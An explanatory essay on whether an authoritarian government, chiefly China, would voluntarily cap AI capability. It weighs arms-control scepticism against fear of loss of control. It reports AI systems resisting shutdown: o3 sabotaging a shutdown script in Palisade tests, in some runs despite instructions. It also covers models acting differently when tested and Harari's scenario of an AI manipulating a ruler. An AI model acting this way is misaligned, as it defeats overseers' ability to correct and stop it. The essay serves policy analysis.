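# Whether an authoritarian government would voluntarily restrain AI development

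## The question and its terms

Capability restraint is a limit on how powerful an artificial intelligence (AI) system may become, or on how a developer may train it. Governments have made many rules about AI, but most concern what a system may say, who may use it, or what it may do with personal data. Whether any government would hold back the technology itself is an open question. The question is different for an authoritarian government because voters cannot remove its rulers, who would need their own reasons to restrain AI development.

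The question is whether an authoritarian government would limit how capable its AI becomes without being forced to, and whether fear of AI could bring it into an agreement with rivals who share that fear. The systems at issue are frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field (US officials shortened the word to "SI" in 2026). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat superintelligence as a theoretical possibility for now and expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction.

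### Authoritarian governments, and why China is the main case

Political scientists define authoritarian rule by how rulers gain and keep power. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) count a government as autocratic if its leader took office other than through reasonably fair, competitive elections or lawful succession to an elected leader. They also include governments that won a fair election and then restricted competition, and those under which the army bars popular parties or dictates important policies. They found 280 such regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people.

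*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It separates closed autocracies, such as China and Saudi Arabia, from electoral autocracies, such as Russia, which hold multiparty elections that fall well short of free and fair. The phrase "answers to no electorate" is therefore literally true of China and true in practice of Russia.

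Geddes and colleagues sort authoritarian regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a single-party regime, which they call "dominant-party", a party organisation controls these and can sometimes constrain the leader. Under personal rule, one man decides policy and appointments. In a monarchy, the royal family has control. They also list military regimes, which play no part in frontier AI.

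The type of regime matters because it affects what rulers risk when they lose power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of ousted personal rulers were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 percent of ousted leaders in party regimes. Regime security, the ruling group's prospect of staying in power, therefore matters more to some rulers personally than to others. It may differ from the country's safety, and also from the leader's own prospects, because the dictatorship outlasts the dictator about half the time.

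China is a single-party regime, Russia comes closest to personal rule, and the Gulf states are monarchies. These labels are approximate. *China's Age of Counterreform*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes China's party-state as sliding back towards personal rule under Xi Jinping. If that is right, the record of single-party regimes is a poorer guide to China's conduct than the label suggests.

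China is the main case because it is the only authoritarian state with frontier AI within reach, and a government that could not build frontier AI anyway gives up nothing by renouncing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5; its chart of selected places includes no Russian or Gulf model. The Chinese company Alibaba released 11, and only OpenAI and Google released more. The research organisation Epoch AI picks the models on this list by hand, so the counts are approximate, but the gap between China and every other autocracy is large. China still trails the leaders. CAISI (2026), a testing centre of the US government, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

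The Chinese state would also have unusual control over the decision. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that experts may advise and citizens may complain within permitted limits, but that no independent unions, campaign groups or lawyers can press the government on AI. Companies are also subordinate to the state. When Meta tried to buy the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving the country during an investigation and eventually blocked the sale. If the leadership chose to restrain AI, few people inside China could stop it, but nobody there could force it to do so.

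### How developers train frontier AI, and what outsiders can count

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training program adjusts. In the first stage of training, the developer splits a huge body of text into fragments, called tokens, and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. By the early 2020s, leading models were training on tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards the desired results. For at least a decade, more data and computing have steadily improved performance.

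A laboratory can hide data and algorithms on a drive, but compute, the processing power used for training, requires physical machinery. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice, the training run would occupy about 35,000 chips for 100 days. That many chips fill a large building and draw tens of megawatts of power.

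Compute is the easiest part of AI development to measure. Several leading developers no longer publish parameter counts or the size of their training data, but Epoch AI can still estimate their compute from the hardware they use and how long they use it. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips, so their origin is also known. For these reasons, proposals for verification, which is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying, rely on compute.

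Compute is only a stand-in for capability. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because of better-chosen data. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A cap on compute would therefore restrain capability less as methods improve, unless governments kept lowering it.

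### Misuse and loss of control

People who speak of the dangers of AI may have different events in mind. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the three groups used in the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and possible loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs. The first two groups differ in intent. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's account of the same review, describes misuse as someone setting out to do harm with AI, and malfunction as the system itself failing or going beyond what its makers intended.

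Loss of control is the extreme case of malfunction, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen. Rewards in training only approximate what the developer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Training also shows what a system does but not why, so a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. Frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested, and some adapt their behaviour. Finally, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources, which would give a very capable system a reason to resist correction. The likelihood of loss of control is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

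Misuse and loss of control call for different responses from a government. A government worried about misuse is worried about hackers, terrorists, foreign agents and, in an authoritarian state, dissidents. It can restrict access and keep the best systems for itself, and it may see a stronger model in its own hands as part of the solution. A government worried about loss of control has to worry about its own laboratories succeeding, and restricting access does not help with that. Fear of loss of control is therefore the more direct reason for capability restraint. But when a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, the state can no longer decide who uses the model. Fear of misuse can then also become a reason to limit what developers build.

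### Four degrees of restraint

Restraint is voluntary if a government could go further but holds back without being threatened. Rendall and colleagues discuss a proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States win the race to superintelligence and then oversee a safety regime from a position of strength. If China submitted to such a regime, it would be coerced, so its restraint would not be voluntary. Restraint caused by a shortage is not voluntary either, because a laboratory without enough chips trains smaller models whatever its government thinks about safety. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names US export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, though according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), China has been catching up despite them.

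Restraint is hard to distinguish from lack of interest. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. But a government that doubts superintelligence is possible, or prefers to spend on factory robots, is not restraining itself, and it would act differently if it changed its mind.

Voluntary restraint comes in four degrees. The mildest is a rule on content and use. Wang reports that Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Tests of major Chinese models have found systematic limits on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. A model with these limits can still be as capable as any other at chemistry or hacking.

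Testing before release is more demanding for a developer. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment of any public service capable of swaying opinion or mobilising people. Such a test can delay a product or keep it off the market, but the company is still free to train a stronger model and use it in-house.

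A unilateral limit on capability is a cap that a government places on its own developers regardless of what its rivals do, such as a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. China has announced no such cap. The nearest precedent from a single-party regime is the Soviet Union's unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests, which began in August 1985 and lasted about a year and a half while the United States kept testing.

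A mutual limit binds several governments at once. The Soviet Union had signed one in 1963, agreeing with the United States and Britain to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For AI there are only proposals. Rendall and colleagues list several, including international restrictions on superintelligence and a worldwide moratorium on frontier development. A safety-based agreement is a mutual limit motivated by a danger that all parties share. A deal in which China accepted limits in return for chips or lower tariffs would also be voluntary, but it would be a trade, lasting only as long as China kept receiving those benefits.

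Observers often mistake evidence about content rules and product tests for evidence about limits on capability, partly because the vocabulary is ambiguous. President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 produced an agreement to cooperate on "AI guardrails", which an American reader may well take to mean barriers against runaway systems. Wang argues that for Beijing, ideological control and regime security are at the core of "AI safety". Both governments can therefore endorse the phrase without agreeing on any limit. The same mistake also appears in careful work. Rendall and colleagues cite, among other references for the view that China is not racing, a *Nature* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI regulation, but a country can lead in regulating AI products while building the strongest models it can. Wang also notes that Beijing moves quickly against products it considers harmful,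 such as chatbots that foster emotional dependency. This is good evidence that the Chinese state could enforce a limit on its companies, but it doesn't show whether the state wants one.

### Three interests and three answers

A ruling group wants three things from AI: economic growth, influence abroad and political control. On growth, a 2017 Chinese state plan aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 Xi urged the government to mobilise national resources to spread AI through the economy. Influence abroad includes military power, export markets and a say in other countries' rules. Political control is the group's hold on information, organisation and force at home, which AI supports by helping censors catch coded language and viral posts early.

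A single investment often serves all three interests, but they can conflict. Chinese businesses would presumably gain from access to the best foreign AI tools, but those tools also answer questions that Chinese ones must not. Wang reports that the state has censored articles urging it to let such tools in, as well as articles on whether China is becoming an "AI island". Here the state appears to have put control ahead of growth. *China's Age of Counterreform* argues more broadly that growth is no longer Beijing's main goal. How a government ranks these interests matters for restraint, because limiting AI capability might slow growth and reduce the government's influence but protect its political control.

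A binding limit would also reduce a government's strategic latitude, which is its freedom to develop and use AI as its interests require, without outside inspection. People hold three views on what an authoritarian government will do. The first is that it will keep its strategic latitude and accept no real limit on capability. The second is that it will stop short of superintelligence because it fears losing power to a system it cannot control. The third is that it will restrain itself only in part, accepting limits on some dangers while it continues to build more capable AI.

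## The case that it will not give up its freedom of action

The sharpest arguments that an authoritarian government will not give up its freedom of action come from Americans advising Washington against an AI treaty. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is the fullest recent version. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American defence think tank that published the paper in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They say the likelihood that any treaty would limit cutting-edge AI work in autocracies is "essentially zero".

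### Five premises

Dodge and Hochberg argue that no state will be a great power without cutting-edge AI of its own, for economic and military reasons. Their best example is from cyberwarfare. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Independent reviewers had checked roughly 198 of them by hand. Dodge and Hochberg infer that a single private firm can now produce offensive cyber capability on a scale no state can match, and they doubt that a rival whose own models are improving would want meaningful rules. If they are right, China will not cap its own developers while others carry on.

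Dodge and Hochberg's second premise is that American and Chinese aims for the world order are "fundamentally at odds", and they point to Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan. In their view, states compete in technology because their political aims conflict, so a treaty about the technology would not remove the cause of the competition.

The third premise, which concerns law, is the only one of the five specifically about authoritarian government. American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, so American laboratories would mostly obey a limit on training. In China the party is above the law, and Dodge and Hochberg expect its members to ensure that Chinese laboratories do not obey. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements, along with German and Soviet breaches of arms treaties. Wang's account of Chinese politics partly supports this, since no independent lawyers or campaign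 groups could make the state keep its commitments. But a party with that much control could also enforce a limit very effectively if it wanted one.

Fourth, the side that is behind gains by slowing the leader. Dodge and Hochberg therefore expect China to sign an agreement gladly, because American laboratories would slow down while Chinese ones secretly sped up, and any provisions for sharing technology would help China further. They see the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025, as a move of this kind. Their precedent is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 scheme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes helped the recipients' weapons programmes.

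The last premise is that nobody can inspect AI. The same model can help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with a phishing campaign and a biologist with a protein in one day, and an inspector would see no difference in it. The inputs that matter are computing time, model parameters, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say that none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings. According to an end note, Claude largely wrote the part of the paper containing this passage, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with the model. That does not make the passage wrong, but it is the least developed part of the argument, because Dodge and Hochberg conclude that inspection is impossible without having examined any particular method.

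Dodge and Hochberg conclude from these premises that the United States should deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the whole range of AI inputs, from chips and cloud access to software and talent, and should itself move "as quickly as possible". If that policy worked, Chinese AI would fall behind for lack of chips rather than through voluntary restraint.

The Gulf monarchies are missing from that list. MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, is a partner in Stargate, a data-centre project that Dodge and Hochberg describe as part of the American effort. Their argument is therefore more about rivals than about autocracies, and much of it applies to Washington too. They quote Vice President Vance telling the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and they expect states in general to undermine any framework that holds them back.

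### Where the argument comes from

Dodge and Hochberg take their scepticism from the strategist Colin Gray, whose *House of Cards* (1992) is subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. Gray's paradox is that states that might fight each other need arms control most but are too hostile to agree on anything important, while states on good terms could agree easily but have no need to. Dodge and Hochberg think that AI makes the problem worse, because governments cannot separate the technology used in weapons from that used by businesses.

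The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is an obvious difficulty for Gray's theory, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A follower of Gray can answer that the ban permitted underground tests and that both arsenals kept growing, so neither side gave up much. This answer makes the theory hard to refute, because any treaty that rivals keep then counts as unimportant. But the theory does predict that China will accept only AI commitments that leave its strength untouched.

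The claim that AI is too general to control also predates the current models. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the sceptics' view that a general-purpose technology from the civilian economy would be exceptionally hard to control, and says a ban on all military uses is likely infeasible.

Another argument concerns the party's competence. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that accidents were the greatest danger from Chinese AI, because the party had a record of pushing ahead with risky technology and handling the resulting disasters badly. If officials hide bad news, leaders may not learn of a danger in time to fear it. The essay is now dated, because it appeared before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and dealt with the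 party's record on matters such as dams and diseases, when there was hardly any record on AI to judge.

### Who else holds the view

Several commentators claim that China would use a slowdown to catch up. An essay from the Gatestone Institute, a conservative American think tank, says that Beijing wants to talk about AI largely because it trails the United States and thinks an agreement would help. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applies the same reasoning to a plan that would slow American companies.

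That plan came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who agrees with the sceptics about a good deal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), supports coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible" and warns that checking compliance will be hard. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer to worries about China is that the United States has other ways to slow it down and is far enough ahead to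 afford reasonable precautions. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so chip controls would also help its business.)

Amodei and the sceptics both want to deny China chips, but they disagree about whether to negotiate as well. Dodge and Hochberg call multilateral AI frameworks "an attack vector". Amodei considers talks worth attempting, as long as the United States does not give up any of its hardware advantage first.

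David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, opposes Amodei's plan, but his reported objection does not concern China. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him calling the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of the rules and small firms could not. Sacks had made the argument about China in June, when, as *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports, he warned that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation. He was speaking about domestic rules, and his warning holds only if China would not slow down in response.

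### Why a laggard might bargain

If China gains when everyone slows down, it has a reason to want a real agreement as well as a reason to cheat on one. How much it wants a real agreement depends on the kind of limit. If the two governments agreed on a ceiling slightly above the best American model, China, which CAISI estimates is about eight months behind, could catch up without cheating and then stay level. A speed limit would be much less attractive, because if both sides progressed at half their present pace, China would stay behind and take twice as long to reach any given American model. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second. It also argues that the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal, but China would not be entering that deal voluntarily.

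The choice between complying and cheating can be written as a simple inequality. Let R be the value to China's leaders of racing openly from behind, E the value of equality under a ceiling that both sides respect, and S the value of overtaking in secret. Dodge and Hochberg's premises imply that S is greater than E and E is greater than R. Let p be the chance that the United States discovers the cheating in time, in which case the treaty collapses and China is back in the open race. Complying is then the better choice if

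E > (1 − p)S + pR, which is the same as p > (S − E) / (S − R).

If R is 0, E is 6 and S is 10, China should comply whenever it sees more than a 40 percent chance of discovery. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the claim about inspection. China cheats if p is close to zero, however much it likes the treaty, but when p is substantial, the same wish to slow the leader becomes a reason to preserve the treaty.

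Dodge and Hochberg would probably reply that the prize is much bigger than this. If the first country to reach superintelligence wins nearly everything, S might be 100, and the required chance of discovery rises to 94 percent. They could add that a ceiling that lets China catch up would end the United States' lead. That is a good reason for the United States to hesitate, but it doesn't show that China would refuse.

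The evidence that China wants to slow the leader is also weaker than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. They describe China's July 2025 proposals as consisting of international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, none of which would cap capability. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September 2026 essay, which proposed that American companies slow down. Beijing might have been expected to welcome that proposal, but the essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and the ministry may have been objecting mainly to that.

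### Whether cheating would stay hidden

The objection that China would cheat counts against a treaty only if China could avoid being caught or avoid consequences once caught. The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign shows that an inspector cannot tell what a model is for, which would defeat a ban on military uses. A limit on capability would avoid this problem because it would apply to the training of any powerful model, whatever its purpose. Inspectors could look for large training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an introduction for general readers, surveys methods that one side could use alone and others that need both sides' cooperation.

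Dodge and Hochberg's last premise is also in tension with their own policy. They say that no one can inspect or cap computing time, yet they want the United States to control China's access to it, including through the cloud and chips already in use. A government that could trace chips well enough to deny them could use much of the same information to check a treaty. They can reasonably reply that the United States and its allies can control exports from their own territory, whereas a treaty would need access to Chinese buildings. Export controls also slow China down even when they leak, whereas a treaty that one side evades slows only the other. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the present controls leak, citing a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Washington has not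 settled on strict enforcement either. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, considers a middle path between enforcement and deal-making with China more likely.

A better reply is that catching a cheater may not matter. Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Versailles treaty and did nothing, because they lacked the political will. In the inequality above, a cheater who is caught but not punished still gets something close to S. But enforcing Versailles would have meant confronting Germany, whereas the United States could respond to Chinese cheating on AI by letting its own companies resume development, which at least some of them would be eager to do. How much this would deter China depends on how fast those companies could catch up after a pause. Dodge and Hochberg can reply that past treaties also kept the United States from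 learning about the weapons the treaties covered.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes testing whether China would agree to restraint. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore have the United States pause AI research and development to show China that it is serious, negotiate hard, and resume only if talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race. Sceptics can object that China would catch up during the pause, and that a government planning to cheat would negotiate just as earnestly as one that meant to comply.

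### How much power AI gives its owner

All of this assumes that a lead in AI quickly turns into power. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes this. It responds to an Anthropic paper on how the competition might stand in 2028, which argues that democracies must stay ahead. The newsletter mocks forecasts in which transformative AI is always two years away, and rejects the assumption that armies and economies would absorb new capabilities almost immediately. If they absorb them slowly, a government that accepts a limit gives up less than Dodge and Hochberg think. The objection about timing is weaker now because, as Amodei describes, AI that helps build its successors has made progress much faster since the summer of 2026. The point about absorption is stronger, though cyberattacks are an exception. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored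 group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The group could use the tool without a new industry or army, although only about four of the intrusions succeeded.

Dodge and Hochberg also assume that whoever builds the strongest system will control it, but their paper contains evidence against this. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. They conclude that the spread of such systems is dangerous, but they do not ask whether China's leaders might fear the same behaviour from a Chinese model. If those leaders did, they might prefer equality to overtaking in secret, and so have a reason to comply even if nobody could inspect them. Dodge and Hochberg might answer that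 the party would still trust its own engineers more than it trusts the United States.

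## The case that fear of losing power will make it stop

Some people expect China's leaders to stop short of superintelligence because the finished system might obey nobody, a reason that Dodge and Hochberg leave out. The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival organisation inside China, so on this view it has a special reason not to build something it cannot command. The best-known advocate of this view is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

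### A race that nobody wins

*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues against what supporters call the "entente" strategy, in which democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep chips from their rivals, and use the resulting military superiority to make those rivals accept their terms. Tegmark's objection is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He thinks that laboratories are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that it would soon far surpass us. He calls the race to build it a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because both sides would lose as soon as either one finished, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

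Tegmark proposes that each country develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and forbid AGI until someone shows that it is safe. He models this on how governments license dangerous products. Regulators require a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing per hour, and he wants similarly quantitative guarantees for AGI. His rules would cover development as well as sale, as existing rules do for biological research that could start a pandemic. The United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, then press the rest of the world to follow.

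The first step would be a unilateral limit on capability, which needs no treaty or inspectors. Most of Dodge and Hochberg's case is about treaties and so doesn't apply to this step. Tegmark told CNBC in 2024, in an interview that Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* reprints, that the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control".

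### What Musk told Chinese officials

Tegmark supported this with a story he had heard from Elon Musk. Musk supposedly told Chinese officials at a high-level meeting in early 2023 that if AGI were built, the superintelligence rather than the party would control China. Tegmark said that Musk "got a very strong reaction", that some of the officials had never considered the idea, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

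Musk's own version is earlier and milder. In a live broadcast in July 2023, he told two members of Congress about his visit to China at the end of May. He said he had warned senior leaders that a superintelligence could usurp the party's power, and added, "I think that resonated" (Butts, *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*). In September he told US senators that he had raised the subject with senior Chinese officials, according to a person in the room cited by Edgerton (2023) in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*.

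The Chinese side of the story is missing, and China's foreign ministry was not immediately available when CNBC asked about it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023), a ministry said in a press release about one of Musk's meetings that he opposed separating the two countries' supply chains. Reuters reported that he also met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, but neither Musk nor the government announced that meeting.

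If Musk gave the warning on his May trip, it also came too late to prompt the draft rules on generative AI. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from a German institute that studies China, dates the draft to April 2023, before he arrived. The final rules came out about six weeks after he left and built on existing rules for synthetic content. Even if Musk hurried them along, they did not limit how capable a model could be. They required public chatbots to pass a review, and in August the regulator approved Ernie Bot and ten other models.

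Musk was not a neutral witness, since Tesla has a factory in Shanghai and he was arguing on the broadcast that China would cooperate on AI. The anecdote is decent evidence that someone raised the idea with senior Chinese officials in 2023, but very weak evidence that they believed it and no evidence that they acted on it.

### Why a dictator is easier to capture

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, argues that autocrats should also fear AI because a dictator who relies on it takes on a subordinate far more powerful than himself. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

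An AI would also need to manipulate fewer people to take over a dictatorship than a democracy. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari imagines an AI that has learned to manipulate the American president. It might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. To take over an authoritarian state, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

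This danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, since an AI that decides which reports reach the ruler might be enough. But the obvious precaution is to keep AI away from the ruler's decisions, and he could do that while his country's laboratories trained ever stronger models. Harari's argument also fits personal rule better than a single-party regime. His examples are Vladimir Putin and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The argument applies to China to the extent that Xi now rules personally.

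Harari does not predict that dictators will be careful, either. In his book *Nexus* he calls them "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", as SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide, quotes him, because they may come to trust AI despite the risk.​­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

Rulers who fear their own generals may be especially tempted to rely on AI, since a machine has no faction or family behind it. Harari gives dictators a reason to fear AI, but he does not share Tegmark's main fear. He told Spotmedia that a single computer taking over the world is "extremely unlikely", and that AI might make centralised states more efficient than democracies.

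### A case built from official statements

Neither Tegmark nor Harari offers much evidence of what Chinese leaders think. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, has tried to supply some in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo last updated on October 13. Eight of its thirteen entries quote officials, state bodies or declarations that China signed. The other five concern scholars and the safety institute that some of them lead.

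Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and in July 2026 he called for keeping AI under human control. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whom Musk reportedly met, warned against "reckless competition among countries".

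The memo shows that Chinese officials know about the risk of losing control of AI and can mention it, so the worry is not purely Western. It also gives foreign negotiators statements to hold Beijing to. But none of the officials it quotes offers to cap what Chinese laboratories build, and none says that AI might unseat the party. Most were also addressing foreigners, and calling for a UN framework is good diplomacy whatever China does at home. The September 2026 safety framework from China's AI standards body is the entry least open to this objection, because its readers include the Chinese developers who would have to act on it.

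The statements are strong evidence only if a government determined to race would be much less likely to make them. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent chance that China would accept a real limit. If a willing government would make such statements 95 percent of the time and an unwilling one 80 percent of the time, hearing them raises the estimate only to 23 percent. These figures are invented, but Dodge and Hochberg would expect the same speeches from a China that planned to cheat. The thirteen entries are also not independent evidence, because Chinese officials follow a common line.

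MIRI also chose the quotations, including those from scholars, to show willingness. The memo quotes Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, telling a panel held by Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng also says that he is not against powerful AI and that he hopes for a "super altruistic" one. MIRI has corrected itself in one place, where the July version introduced Xi's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. The October version removes that description and keeps Xi's words about measures to "forestall loss of control".

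Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, does not appear in the memo, although protecting the party is his job. In September 2026 he listed six risks from AI and put the threat to "political security" first, as Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. But the threat he described was hostile people using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. An expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website presents loss of control as a threat to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Tegmark's argument works only if Chinese leaders connect the two fears and see an uncontrolled AI as a threat to the party in particular, and there is little public sign that they do.

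### Four premises

The argument that a ruler will stop short of superintelligence can be written as four premises:

1. The ruler believes that superintelligence is possible.
2. The ruler believes that nobody could control it.
3. The ruler values keeping power above the economic and military gains from building it.
4. The ruler expects rivals to stop too.

A ruler who rejects the first premise will see no reason to stop, and will treat each stronger model as an ordinary product. Chinese opinion on this premise may be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with ours and threatens human survival. But in *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) says the article did not call for slowing down, and has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

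Without the second premise, fear of losing power becomes a reason to develop AI faster. A superintelligence that obeyed the party would be the strongest instrument of political control ever built, and a leadership worried about its own survival would badly want one.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) recalls that when Jack Ma's financial company Ant Group grew too powerful, regulators stopped its share sale and forced it to restructure. That shows the party was willing to damage a valuable company to keep control. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the crackdown on technology companies as a phase that lasted from 2020 to late 2022, after which the government loosened its rules to revive growth. Ant was also already large when regulators acted, and if the party waited until an AI system was visibly too powerful,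 it might be too late to restrain it.

Tegmark would drop the fourth premise, since he thinks each government should stop regardless of what the others do. His argument holds if the ruler is certain that any superintelligence would escape control, because building one would then only add a second way to lose power. But if the ruler is less sure and a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, stopping may not save the party, and even a modest chance of controlling its own system looks attractive.

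The conclusion is limited even if all four premises hold. A ruler who fears only systems that escape control will still want the strongest system that stays under control, and no one knows how strong that can be. Developers could build a series of stronger and stronger models that each seemed safe in tests, and pass the limit without noticing.

### Three objections

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on the Communist Party's fear of losing power to limit Chinese AI. Similar predictions about the internet were all wrong. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while building a regulatory system to limit what AGI may do at home. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* attributes a similar ambition to Beijing.

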